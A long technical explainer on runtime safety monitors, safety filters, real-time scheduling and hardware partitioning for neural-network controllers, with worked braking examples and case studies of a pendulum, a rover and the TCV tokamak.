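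### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary van. Its fallback controller applies the brakes fully, which slows it at 5 m/s². The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the vehicle keeps a constant speed during that time. If the fallback takes over immediately, the vehicle needs the following distance to stop:

- During the brake delay it covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres.
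- While braking it covers 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

The total is 12 metres, so a vehicle at this speed is in a recoverable state if the van is more than 12 metres away. But a monitor that switched only at 12 metres could switch too late. If the van is 12.1 metres away at one check and the AI stays in command for another 0.1 seconds, the vehicle will be only about 11 metres from the van at the next check, and it may be going faster.

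Assume that the AI can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². In the worst case, it does so for a whole control cycle of 0.1 seconds before the fallback takes over:

1. During the cycle the vehicle covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 10.2 m/s.
3. During the brake delay it covers 10.2 × 0.2 = 2.04 metres.
4. While braking it covers 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 metres.

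These distances add up to 13.45 metres. The monitor can leave the AI in command for another cycle if the van is farther away than that, and otherwise it has to switch. Doubling the cycle to 0.2 seconds moves the switching point to about 14.9 metres:

| | 0.1 s cycle | 0.2 s cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered under the AI | 1.01 m | 2.04 m |
| Speed when the fallback takes over | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
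| Distance covered during the brake delay | 2.04 m | 2.08 m |
| Braking distance | 10.40 m | 10.82 m |
| Switching distance | 13.45 m | 14.94 m |

Most of the extra 1.5 metres comes from the longer time under the AI's command, and the rest from the higher speed. A slow monitor therefore has to take command from the AI earlier.

If the monitor can read the AI's command before the motors carry it out, it doesn't have to allow for the worst possible command. Suppose the AI commands the vehicle to hold its speed for the next 0.1 seconds. The vehicle will travel 1 metre in that time and then need 12 metres to stop, so the monitor can accept the command at any distance above 13 metres. Yang and colleagues make the general point that switching logic can be less conservative when the control input is known.

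### Switching, clamping, correcting, voting and blending

Simplex uses either the AI's command or the fallback's. A control element can also change the AI's command or combine it with other commands, and each method requires different knowledge of the machine.

| Method | What the control element does | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Uses the AI's command or the fallback's | The fallback's recoverable region, and how far the AI can move the machine in one cycle |
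| Clamping | Cuts the command to a fixed range or rate of change | Limits that are safe in every state the machine can reach |
| Minimal correction | Changes the command as little as safety allows | How the state responds to each command, and a valid barrier function |
| Voting | Uses the majority or middle output of several controllers | How far correct outputs can differ |
| Blending | Uses a weighted average of two commands | Which mixtures are safe in the current state |

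Clamping is the simplest method, and it is often enough to stop a network from damaging a motor with an extreme command. It can't prevent a collision by itself. A limit of 2 m/s² still allows the vehicle to accelerate into the van, while a limit low enough to be safe near the van would make the vehicle useless on an open road. But clamping can support the other methods. For example, the switching distance of 13.45 metres is valid only if something outside the AI, such as a clamp, keeps the vehicle's acceleration below 2 m/s².

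A minimal correction usually relies on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive or zero in the states the designer allows and negative elsewhere. The control element keeps h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, the machine can approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of approach shrinks too, and at the boundary h is not allowed to decrease.

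For the vehicle, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the van, v is the speed and b is the maximum braking of 5 m/s². It is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. (This leaves out the brake delay to keep the formula short.) If the vehicle accelerates at u, its speed changes at the rate u and the distance at the rate −v, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

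u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 10 m/s with α = 1 per second, the limits are as follows:

| Distance to the van | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 14 m | +2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 16 m | 6 m | −2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the AI commands an acceleration below the limit, the control element passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the limit. If the AI never braked, the control element would gradually reduce its commands from 24 metres onwards. A switching monitor would let the AI continue for longer and then brake as hard as possible. With α = 2 the correction would start at 17 metres and be more abrupt, so α sets the trade-off between early, gentle interventions and late, hard ones.

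A machine with several motors has many possible corrections, and the control element looks for the smallest. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is now a list of commands, it solves this problem in every cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x), with u within the limits of the motors

∇h(x) is the gradient of h, the list of rates at which h changes with each state variable. The condition is linear in u and the quantity to minimise is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can often solve in well under a millisecond when it is small. Engineers call the whole arrangement a safety filter. The condition applies to continuous time, so a filter that acts once per cycle needs an extra margin, for the same reason as the monitor in the braking example.

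The main difficulty is finding h. In every allowed state, at least one command within the motors' limits must satisfy the condition. Suppose a designer chose h = d − 2 to keep the vehicle at least 2 metres from the van. The rate of change of this function is −v, which doesn't depend on the command, so the filter couldn't correct the AI. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the search for a suitable barrier function as NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow. Researchers therefore solve simplified versions, which can miss functions that would have worked.

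Voting requires the least knowledge of the machine, but it works badly when correct controllers can disagree. Sha and colleagues describe an "upgrade paradox" in systems where three computers vote on each output. If engineers improve the software on one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the whole system fails.

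In their alternative, model-based voting, one computer leads and commands the machine while the others check whether the machine's behaviour satisfies agreed requirements. If a majority find a violation, they remove the leader. Sha and colleagues state that the leader is removed within twice the longest sampling period after the violation becomes detectable. If that period is 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 10 m/s could travel 2 metres before the removal, so the requirements have to allow for that distance.

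Blending gives smooth commands, but the average of two safe commands is not always safe. If the AI steers left around the van and the fallback steers right, the average command sends the vehicle straight into it. Blends are easier to analyse when only braking is involved. If the AI commands +2 m/s² and the fallback −5 m/s², an equal blend slows the vehicle at 1.5 m/s². At 16 metres the barrier condition above requires braking of at least 2 m/s², so the AI's share of the blend could be at most 43%. A designer who can calculate this limit already knows enough to use a safety filter, so blending is hard to justify as a safety mechanism.

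### Returning control to the AI

After a rejection, the control element needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returns control as soon as the AI's next command passes the check, the system can start chattering, with control jumping rapidly between the two controllers.

Suppose the cart is again at 0.5 metres and moving towards the wall at 0.6 m/s, and the AI keeps commanding full acceleration towards the wall. The monitor rejects the first command, and the fallback slows the cart for three cycles. V has then fallen far enough that the monitor accepts the AI's command for one cycle before rejecting it again. Continuing the calculation shows that the AI gets about one cycle in every three or four. The cart stays inside the ellipse throughout, but its motor reverses direction several times a second, which wears out the hardware and would be very uncomfortable for a passenger.

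Hysteresis prevents this by using separate thresholds for taking and returning control. The monitor might switch to the fallback when V could reach 1 and return control to the AI only once V is below 0.5. For this cart, the proof that V falls also shows that it falls by at least about 55% of its current value per second, so the fallback needs at most 1.25 seconds to bring V from 1 to 0.5. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* treats such timely convergence as a requirement for any controller in a Simplex design. A safe but slow fallback would keep the AI out of command longer than necessary.

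Returning control too early can also use up a safety margin. Suppose the monitor in the braking example takes over with the van 13.4 metres away. If the fallback kept control, it would stop the vehicle 1.4 metres short of the van. But the switching distance shrinks as the vehicle slows, and at about 4 m/s, 3 metres from the van, the original rule would accept the AI again. If the AI still hasn't detected the van and accelerates for one cycle, the monitor rejects it at the next check, and the vehicle stops almost touching the van. The rule still prevents a collision, but a designer would probably prefer to let the fallback finish the stop.

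Neither hysteresis nor a waiting period fixes the cause of a rejection. If the network has misread the scene, it may well do so again when it regains control. A designer can limit how many times it regains control, for example by leaving the fallback in control after three rejections in ten minutes until a person has checked the machine.

The transfer should also be smooth. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and *Automatic Three-Point Landing of a UAV with H∞-Control in D-Implementation* (Sedlmair, Theis and Thielecke, 2019) describes it as correct initialisation when switching control laws. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors. This total can keep growing while the controller is out of command, because its commands have no effect, and its first command on returning may be extreme. Engineers can avoid this by setting the controller's internal values so that its first new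 command matches the last one the motors received. A neural network with memory has a similar problem if it takes its own earlier commands as inputs. It should instead receive the commands the machine carried out, which were not its own during a fallback period.

Sha and colleagues' procedure for replacing a controller while the machine is running can also be used for an AI component. The new controller first receives live data and computes commands, which the system monitors but doesn't use. The system switches over only after these commands settle. This is a useful check that the network is running and producing sensible commands, but it can't show how the network will behave once its commands start to affect its inputs.

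Smoothness matters less when the fallback takes over. If the fallback increased its braking evenly over half a second for passenger comfort, the vehicle would need about 2.4 metres more to stop from 10 m/s. A designer who wants a gentle takeover has to include that distance in the recoverable region.

### The cost of caution

Every rejection, even a correct one, makes the machine slow down, interrupt its task or do it less well. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that indiscriminate refusal prevents useful work, so a robot's safety and its ability to do its task have to be evaluated together.

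Even a small error rate can cause frequent interruptions because the monitor runs so often. Suppose a monitor that checks ten outputs a second rejects one acceptable output in 10,000. It will interrupt the machine about every 17 minutes. If each interruption stops work for 30 seconds, the machine loses about 3% of its working time.

A high rate of intervention may mean that the network issues many dangerous commands or that the monitor is too cautious and rejects many harmless ones. To find out which, engineers can replay the rejected commands in a simulator, without intervention or with a later one, and count how many would have caused harm. They also need to measure how long the fallback is in control and how much worse the machine does its job, since a hundred small corrections by a safety filter may disrupt the machine's work less than one emergency stop.

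Much of the lost performance comes from what the designer doesn't know. The braking example assumed that the brakes can slow the vehicle at 5 m/s², but on a wet road they might manage only 3 m/s². If the monitor still used the dry-road switching distance, the vehicle could hit the van at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). If the designer always assumes a wet road, the switching distance rises from 13.5 to 20.4 metres, and the AI loses command much earlier even on dry days. To keep the switching distance at 13.5 metres under that assumption, the vehicle would have to travel at about 7.9 m/s instead of 10 m/s in all weather, which is 21% slower.

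Measuring such changes while the machine is running can avoid some of this loss. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) note in *RSimplex* that Simplex relies on a fixed model of the machine and may fail if physical damage changes how the machine behaves. Their example is an inverted pendulum on a cart whose damaged wheels increase the friction. They add a verified monitor that estimates how far the machine departs from its model. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system switches to the fallback, even when the state is still well inside the recoverable region. They also design the fallback to tolerate a range of changes. The method still requires known bounds on how much the machine can change, and the analysis assumes that the sensors and actuators work.

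The monitor also rejects some commands unnecessarily because it only approximates the recoverable region. In the cart example, the AI's command would have taken the cart to 0.57 metres at 0.75 m/s, where V is 1.18, so the monitor rejected it. But if the fallback took over in that state, the cart would get no farther than 0.81 metres before turning back, 19 centimetres from the wall. The state was recoverable, but the ellipse was too small to include it. Yang and colleagues describe the same effect in methods that calculate in advance which states a machine can reach. These methods overestimate the set of reachable states to be safe, and the overestimate tends to grow as they predict further ahead, which causes unnecessary switches to the fallback.

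Online reachability reduces these errors by doing part of the calculation while the machine is running. Starting from the measured state and the AI's actual command, the monitor computes the states the machine could reach in the next cycle. The calculation covers only a fraction of a second, so its overestimate stays small. Yang and colleagues combine it with a precomputed barrier certificate, which covers the unlimited time the fallback might need. For the cart, a monitor could also simulate the fallback from the predicted state until the cart is back inside the ellipse. It would then accept the command that the ellipse alone rejects, provided the simulation allowed for measurement errors and disturbances.

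The calculation must finish within one control cycle, and it gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Yang and colleagues cite an online method tested on systems with up to 30 variables. For larger machines, they suggest dividing the possible states and commands into blocks and computing the reachable states for each block in advance. At run time the monitor only looks up the right block, but it must assume the worst state in that block, so it again rejects some commands unnecessarily.

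A designer can also enlarge the region itself. Wang and colleagues do this by using several candidate fallback controllers, since one may be able to handle a state that another can't. In the braking example, a second fallback that steers into an empty lane might let the AI keep control closer to the van. The engineers would then have to verify the steering manoeuvre as well, and the monitor would need a reliable way to tell whether the lane is empty.

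## How is the AI kept within real-time deadlines?

A monitor can only check an output that has arrived, and neural networks sometimes produce outputs late. Designers try to make the network's running time more regular, but for safety they mostly rely on a control element that runs on its own schedule whether or not the network's output has arrived.

How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on the task. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) delayed the commands of otherwise unchanged networks driving a simulated car. With up to 100 ms of extra delay, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. With 200 ms, it completed fewer than 9%, and the collision rate was at least 83%. Because delay alone can cause such failures, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026)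 treats timing and output stability as separate properties and proposes that manufacturers measure both before selling a medical device.

### Why inference time varies

Many neural networks do almost the same arithmetic for every input, so much of the variation in their running time comes from the computer. *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems* (Buttazzo, 2024) explains that developers created today's AI software and accelerators (chips that speed up neural networks, such as graphics processors, or GPUs) for applications where timing was not an issue. The developers optimised average speed, which a rare slow run barely affects.

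These systems also tend to run each network without interruption. Suppose the shuttle has a second network that reads road signs in up to 50 ms, while the obstacle network needs up to 40 ms. If the sign reader starts at 4 ms, the obstacle network has to wait until 54 ms and finishes at 94 ms, after its 80 ms deadline. Engineers call this priority inversion because an urgent task waits for a less urgent one.

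The operating system also adds delays. In a typical GPU program, the main processor (the CPU) detects new data, hands the work to the GPU, waits for it to finish and passes on the result. Under Linux, drivers, interrupts and the scheduler can delay any of these steps. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, reserved a CPU core for the program that launched five image-recognition networks, then ran each network 50,000 times while other programs kept the computer's disk and memory busy. One network, EfficientNet-B0, had a median time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took about 98 ms longer than its fastest. For the other four, the gap was between 1 and 2.2 ms.

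A stall of 98 ms would make the shuttle miss its deadline, even though the network normally needs less than a millisecond. Testers could easily overlook such a stall because collecting 50,000 runs at ten frames a second takes 83 minutes. Giving the program a higher priority doesn't necessarily help. *FALCON* (2026), which runs a camera network for driving on a programmable chip, reports that real-time priority made the slowest runs even slower, while reserving whole processor cores shortened them. Sinha and colleagues' result shows that a reserved core isn't always enough.

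Programs on separate cores can still slow each other down because they share memory. *PairSight* (2026) models the running time of one step of a neural network on a shared GPU as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

Here T_compute is the time for the arithmetic, and N_miss is the number of times the step has to use the shared cache or main memory. Each access takes L_base when nothing else is running, plus a queueing delay, Q_shared, that grows with the memory traffic of other programs. This delay can greatly slow a step that mostly moves data, but it has little effect on a step that does a lot of arithmetic on little data.

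This can also slow the control element. *Ripple* (2026) measured a chip whose CPU and GPU share the same memory, and found that the average time for a CPU memory access rose from 126.1 to 283.7 nanoseconds when the GPU was reading heavily. A control program that makes 10,000 such accesses one after another would therefore spend 2.8 ms on them instead of 1.3 ms, even though its own code and core are unchanged. The effect depended on whether the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own 24 MB cache. The CPU could read about 150 GB per second when the data fitted, but only about 85 GB per second when it didn't.

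Models that write text also vary in response time because longer answers take longer to generate. *FactorDrive* (2026), a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, took a median of 3.42 seconds per scene on a powerful data-centre GPU, and the paper attributes part of the variation to the length of the text. The shuttle would travel 17 metres in that time, so such a model could suggest a route but couldn't run within a 100 ms control cycle.

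Some computers have much more consistent run times. On a recent server CPU, *GDEV-AI* (2026) measured a median of about 24.8 ms for the network ResNet-50, and 99% of runs finished within about 25.0 ms. But at ten frames a second, one of the slowest 1% of runs still occurs every ten seconds on average. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for AI in vehicles, uses the time within which 99.9% of runs finish, which leaves out one frame every 100 seconds on average. A stricter percentile would need longer tests, and the benchmark's developers wanted a test to take about a day rather than weeks. The 99.9% figure is reasonable for comparing products, but it doesn't give a safety engineer an upper bound on run time.

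### Time-triggered scheduling

An event-triggered system starts a task when something happens, such as a camera frame arriving. A time-triggered system starts each task at a fixed time in a timetable that engineers work out in advance. In the shuttle, the timetable could start the obstacle network at 5 ms and the sign reader at 50 ms. The obstacle network would finish by 45 ms and the sign reader by 100 ms, so neither would have to wait for the other.

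This works only if the time limits in the timetable are correct. If the sign reader once took 98 ms and nothing could interrupt it, it would finish at 148 ms, well into the next cycle. The obstacle network, which should have started at 105 ms, would then finish at 188 ms and miss its deadline at 180 ms.

Buttazzo describes a method that divides a network into stages, so the computer can switch to a more urgent task between them. If the sign reader had five stages of 10 ms each, the obstacle network would wait at most 10 ms for it. The method also sets priorities within a single camera image. A lidar finds the objects, the system cuts each one out of the image, and the network examines the nearest objects first. When the computer is busy, it examines distant objects less often.

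Running one network at a time is predictable but wastes some of the accelerator's capacity. *DARIS* (2025) describes this trade-off in an earlier scheduler called Clockwork. Networks that share a GPU finish more work in total but interfere with each other, so engineers have to allow for worst-case run times much longer than the usual ones.

A timetable can also govern access to memory. *MultiVic* (2025) notes that real-time multi-core processors typically give each core fixed time slots on the shared connection to memory. With four cores and equal slots, each core gets a quarter of the time no matter how busy the others are, but it can't use a slot that another core leaves idle. According to the paper, GPUs are not time-predictable because of how they execute programs and share memory. It proposes a processor with several simpler cores designed for neural networks.

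### Timeouts and freshness checks

Engineers often can't determine a reliable upper limit on a network's running time, but they can limit how long the control element waits. This timeout works only if the control element can't get stuck while waiting. If it calls the GPU's driver and waits for the call to return, a stall in the driver stalls it too. It is safer for the control element to check a mailbox at set times and continue if the mailbox is empty.

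A result can also reach the control element on schedule and still be too old. Suppose the shuttle's network slows down and takes 110 ms per frame, while the camera delivers a frame every 100 ms. If the frames wait in a queue, the network falls another 10 ms behind with each one. After 100 frames, results still arrive every 110 ms, but the latest is based on a frame captured 1.1 seconds earlier, and the shuttle has travelled 5.5 metres since then.

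A mailbox that holds only the newest frame prevents this, because the network skips the frames it has no time to process. In this example, its results would never be more than about 210 ms old. The control element still needs to check each result's freshness by comparing the time stamp of the original measurement with the current time, and reject the result if it is too old. It should attach the time stamp itself or keep its own record of it, since a faulty AI component might put a new time stamp on an old result.

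A timeout turns a late answer into a missing one, which the fallback controller can handle. As long as the fallback can cope, late answers affect performance rather than safety. The timeout doesn't make the network faster, though, and if late answers are frequent, the machine will spend much of its time under the fallback. Designers therefore also try to prevent late answers by dividing up the hardware.

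### Partitioning processors and memory

*SP-IMPact* (2025) points out that virtual machines may still share the last-level cache (the last fast storage before main memory) and the connection to memory, even when a hypervisor gives each one its own processor cores and memory. A busy neural network in one virtual machine can therefore slow down the control element in another.

Cache colouring divides the shared cache among virtual machines. A memory block's address determines which part of the cache can hold a copy of it, so a hypervisor can give each virtual machine only the blocks that map to its own part. This prevents the network from pushing the control element's data out of the cache. *H-MBR* (2025) notes, however, that the method depends on the details of the particular chip and may leave some of the cache unused when the load is light.

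Memory bandwidth reservation limits how much data each virtual machine or core can move in a given period. For example, the hypervisor might allow the AI's cores 2 MB per millisecond, count their memory accesses and pause any core that has used up its allowance until the next millisecond begins. The control element can then rely on having the remaining bandwidth.

The memory bandwidth available to share depends on where requests go. Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, and its advertised speed assumes that requests are spread across them. If every request goes to the same bank, the requests have to queue. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) found that the bandwidth engineers can guarantee is therefore surprisingly small, and has stayed almost the same across several generations of memory. A limit on total traffic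 has to assume this worst case to guarantee anything, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each bank.

Engineers also have to check that a limit takes effect. On the chip that *Ripple* examined, the system accepted a limit on the CPU's clock speed but did not apply it, and changing priorities did not alter the GPU's share of memory bandwidth.

GPUs have their own partitioning methods. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested three of them on NVIDIA hardware. They first found the highest rate at which each network could run alone without exceeding its time limit. Then they ran a second copy beside it, gradually increased that copy's rate, and counted how often the first one exceeded its limit.

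| Method | What it divides | What happened under load |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service | Nothing fixed; it lets programs share the GPU with less switching between them | Fewer late results than ordinary sharing for larger networks, but no real isolation |
| Multi-Instance GPU | Computing units and memory, in hardware | Almost no late results for a medium-sized network; some for a large one at high rates |
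| Green Contexts | Computing units only | Poor isolation on a small Jetson Orin Nano board; nearly ideal on the larger Orin AGX |

The poor result on the Orin Nano probably had more to do with power limits than with memory. With two networks running, the board approached its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum. Martín and colleagues repeated the test at a fixed clock speed on the Orin AGX, which can draw more power, and most of the late results disappeared. Partitioning the computing units is therefore little use if the partitions can together exhaust a shared power budget.

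Partitioning also makes each network slower. On the Orin Nano, ConvNeXt Base processed 58 images a second with the whole GPU but only 35 with half of it, so each image took about 29 ms instead of 17 ms. A designer may accept the slowdown if the processing time is more dependable.

Sinha and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA, instead remove the CPU from the loop. The GPU checks for new sensor data, runs the network and writes the result itself, while the CPU only sets up the program and supervises it. In the test with busy background programs, this cut the gap between the slowest and fastest runs to between 9 and 86 microseconds for the five networks. In a second test, which sent a camera image through the computer to a screen, the longest delay fell from 18.83 to 13.35 ms, and the variation from 4.83 to 0.66 ms.

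This design gives up some of the separation the control element is meant to provide, because the logic that sequences the data now runs on the same GPU as the network. The CPU can signal the program to stop, but the GPU checks for that signal only once per pass, so a computation that never finished would presumably never reach the check. A designer could still put a separate monitor and fallback between the GPU's output and the motors. The design also does not control contention for the GPU's cache and memory. The camera test displayed its output on a screen and did not control a physical machine.

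### The pendulum from sensor to motor

Nesti and colleagues combine several of these remedies in their pendulum system, which they described in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 journal article. Their hypervisor, CLARE, can separate the virtual machines, partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. (Two of the seven authors sit on the board of Accelerat, the company behind CLARE, and a third works there.) They call the virtual machine with the control element the safe domain and the one with Linux and the network the rich domain.

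Circuits on the chip read the two angle sensors, called encoders, 16,000 times a second, so the readings that the Control program collects every 4 ms are never more than about 63 microseconds old. Control uses them to calculate the angles of the arm and the rod and how fast each is changing. It writes these four numbers to a port, a mailbox that holds only the newest message and that the Linux side keeps checking. The network returns a single number, the motor command, through a second port. Control then sends the motor either that command or the fallback command from the safe controller.

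The safety monitor runs every 2 ms and has the highest priority in the safe domain, so the other programs there shouldn't delay it. It checks the network's port for a fresh message and applies an ellipsoid test like the one for the cart in the previous section. The paper calls the quantity xᵀPx an instability index.

When the index reaches 1, at the edge of the ellipsoid, the monitor switches to the safe controller. It returns control to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1, a threshold chosen by experiment. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so at 0.1 the pendulum is still about 32% of the way from balance to the edge. In one test, the pendulum was pushed while the network was balancing it. The network drove it towards instability, so the monitor switched to the safe controller, then returned control to the network once the pendulum had settled.

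In 10,000 samples, the round trip from the safe domain to the network took between 288.579 and 3,975.657 microseconds. The longest trip took almost 14 times as long as the shortest and left about 24 microseconds of the cycle. The steps that the authors timed separately in the safe domain, such as reading the sensors and computing the index, added up to less than 13 microseconds even at their longest measured times. Nearly all of the delay and its variation therefore came from outside the safe domain.

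That maximum is not a worst-case bound. If late results occur independently, finding none in 10,000 samples shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one cycle in 3,300 is late. At 250 cycles a second, that could still mean a late result about every 13 seconds, which the freshness check would have to catch. The measurements are better evidence that the network is usually available than that it always meets its deadline.

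These figures don't show the delay between a measurement and the command based on it. Each of Control's steps takes only a few microseconds, while the network takes at least 289 microseconds to produce a command. If Control runs through its steps without pausing, the command it reads must be the network's response to the previous cycle's measurement, which is 4 ms old. This delay matters little as long as it is constant and the engineers allow for it when they design the controller.

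The monitor checks only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require it to predict the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because time and computing power were limited, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. In simulation, they tested points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the safe controller recovered from every point tested. They note that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

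### The rover

Nesti and colleagues' second system is a small four-wheeled rover that has to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long, with two turns and a few obstacles. Its lidar delivers data ten times a second, which sets the control cycle at 100 ms. The safe domain reduces the lidar data to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side. It sends these to the network, which returns a forward speed and a turning rate. A timer limits how long the safe domain waits for this output.

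The safety monitor uses the same three distances to place the rover in one of several zones. Far from any obstacle, the network's command goes straight to the motors. In the outermost safety zone the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the next one to 1 m/s. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again. (The network and the monitor both depend on the lidar, so a faulty lidar could mislead them together.)

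Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment, because the wheels slip on the smooth floor and the braking distance is hard to calculate. They tested the limits by driving the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. For the sides, they rely partly on the network's own limit of 1 m/s.

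In normal driving, this limit means that only the innermost zone can affect the network, so the researchers created two dangerous situations. In one, they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The safe controller ordered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. A rover moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm in that time, before it begins to brake.

The other was a simulated attack, in which a message sent to the rich domain doubled the network's output so it could command speeds of up to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more than usual, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training, and the safe controller repeatedly slowed it near the walls. It reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. The authors concede that this may not be a proper cyber-attack. The test shows that the safe domain can limit excessive speeds, but it doesn't test whether an intruder in the rich domain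 could get through the hypervisor.

In 10,000 trials with a 64-byte message, more than 99% of round trips between the two domains took 10 microseconds or less, which is 0.01% of the rover's cycle and would be 0.25% of the pendulum's. If messages travel as fast in the pendulum system, most of its delay of up to 4 ms must come from Linux and the AI software. The neural network's arithmetic is unlikely to be the main cause, because the network has only 769 parameters.

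The rover's safe domain also runs Linux, unlike the pendulum's, because it needed existing drivers and the robotics software ROS 2. It has no Internet access or unnecessary services, but its control element is still exposed to some of the delays that separation is meant to prevent. The control element finished within 100 ms in all 3,000 measured runs, but its long cycle leaves much more room for delays than the pendulum's.

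Both networks are small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The rover's has about 10,700 parameters, while networks that recognise objects in camera images often have millions and need an accelerator. The experiments therefore don't show how well the design would control contention from an accelerator. Nesti and colleagues plan to run larger networks on the same chips' programmable logic, which they say will need a comprehensive timing analysis.

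Separating the two domains on the rover also took effort. Every device had to belong to one domain or the other. The lidar and motors went to the safe domain and the camera and Internet connection to the rich domain, so the engineers had to divide the Ethernet and USB ports the same way, which made testing and debugging harder. The safe domain needed two of the four processor cores, compared with one in the pendulum system. The engineers also needed several attempts to get the link between the two copies of ROS 2 right.

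### Moving coordination into programmable hardware

In both of these systems, software decides whether a result is fresh and which command to use. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose moving this kind of decision into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The pendulum already uses an FPGA to read its sensors. Borghoff and colleagues would use one to coordinate several AI components, such as those in a swarm of drones, along with their human operators.

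The AI components would stay in software. Whenever one produced a result, it would send the FPGA a token, and the full result would stay in ordinary memory. A token is a short record that can include the topic, sender, confidence level, time stamp, priority and time-to-live (how long the token remains valid). The FPGA's circuits would follow rules based on Petri nets, a mathematical model in which an action can happen only when the required tokens are present.

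A temporal gate would block tokens that are too old or too early. If the shuttle used this system, the obstacle network's token might have a time stamp of 5 ms and a time-to-live of 75 ms, and the gate would reject it after 80 ms. An authorisation gate would block a sensitive action until it received a token confirming a person's approval. Other rules could require several components to agree within a set time before a mission starts. Separate circuits close to the motors would limit thrust and handle emergency stops independently of the FPGA.

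Unlike software, a dedicated circuit doesn't have to wait for an operating system to schedule it, and a program can't skip a gate if the only path to the motors leads through it. But the machine would still need a fallback for when a token expires, and the gates would let through a wrong answer that arrived on time and with high confidence.

Borghoff and colleagues argue that real-time autonomous systems fail mainly because of uncontrolled interactions between components rather than poor reasoning, but they give no failure data to support this. They describe the paper as a conceptual contribution and present no prototype or measurements. The problems they leave open include how to stop one component's tokens from crowding out another's, and how to change the rules when a drone joins or leaves the swarm mid-mission without losing the hardware's guarantees.

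## How have fusion experiments, aircraft and road vehicles divided control?

Engineers have let learned models command fusion experiments, a fighter aircraft and cars on public roads, and they have divided control differently each time. This section compares the systems on five points: what supplies the AI component's input, what activates it, what integrates its output, what takes over if it fails, and what the engineers measured. The fusion researchers published the most detail, including their timing, their errors and, in one case, a run that went wrong.

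### The learned controller on the TCV tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, a very hot and electrically charged gas. A control system continually adjusts the coil voltages to keep the plasma in the right position and shape. If the control system fails, the plasma can hit the wall or end in a disruption, a sudden collapse that can put large forces on the machine.

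The Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne runs a research tokamak called TCV. Engineers conventionally calculate the coil currents and voltages in advance, then add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's height, radial position and current. Another loop usually estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and corrects it. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced all of these with one neural network. They trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, adjusting the network to raise a score for how closely the plasma matched its targets.

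The conventional controller still starts every experiment. It forms the plasma and holds it until a preset time, 0.0872 seconds in the first demonstration, when the control system hands over to the network. A clock therefore activates the network, whatever state the plasma is in. The control system then repeats the following cycle every 100 microseconds, a thousand times as often as the shuttle's:

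1. It reads 34 wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 magnetic field probes and the currents in 19 coils. With one extra measurement of the difference between two coil currents, this makes 92 numbers.
2. It adds the targets for that moment, such as the plasma current and the outline of the plasma.
3. The network calculates 19 voltages, one for each coil circuit.
4. The power supplies apply them.

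The network has only 50 microseconds to run in each cycle, because signal processing and logging take up the rest. It has about 266,000 parameters, few enough to fit in the processor's cache, so it largely avoids waiting for main memory, which slows down bigger networks. Degrave and colleagues compiled it into code that they describe as guaranteed to finish in time, and ran an automated timing test on every compiled network before using it. The test can't prove an upper bound on the running time, but that time is more predictable for a small network that does the same arithmetic in every cycle.

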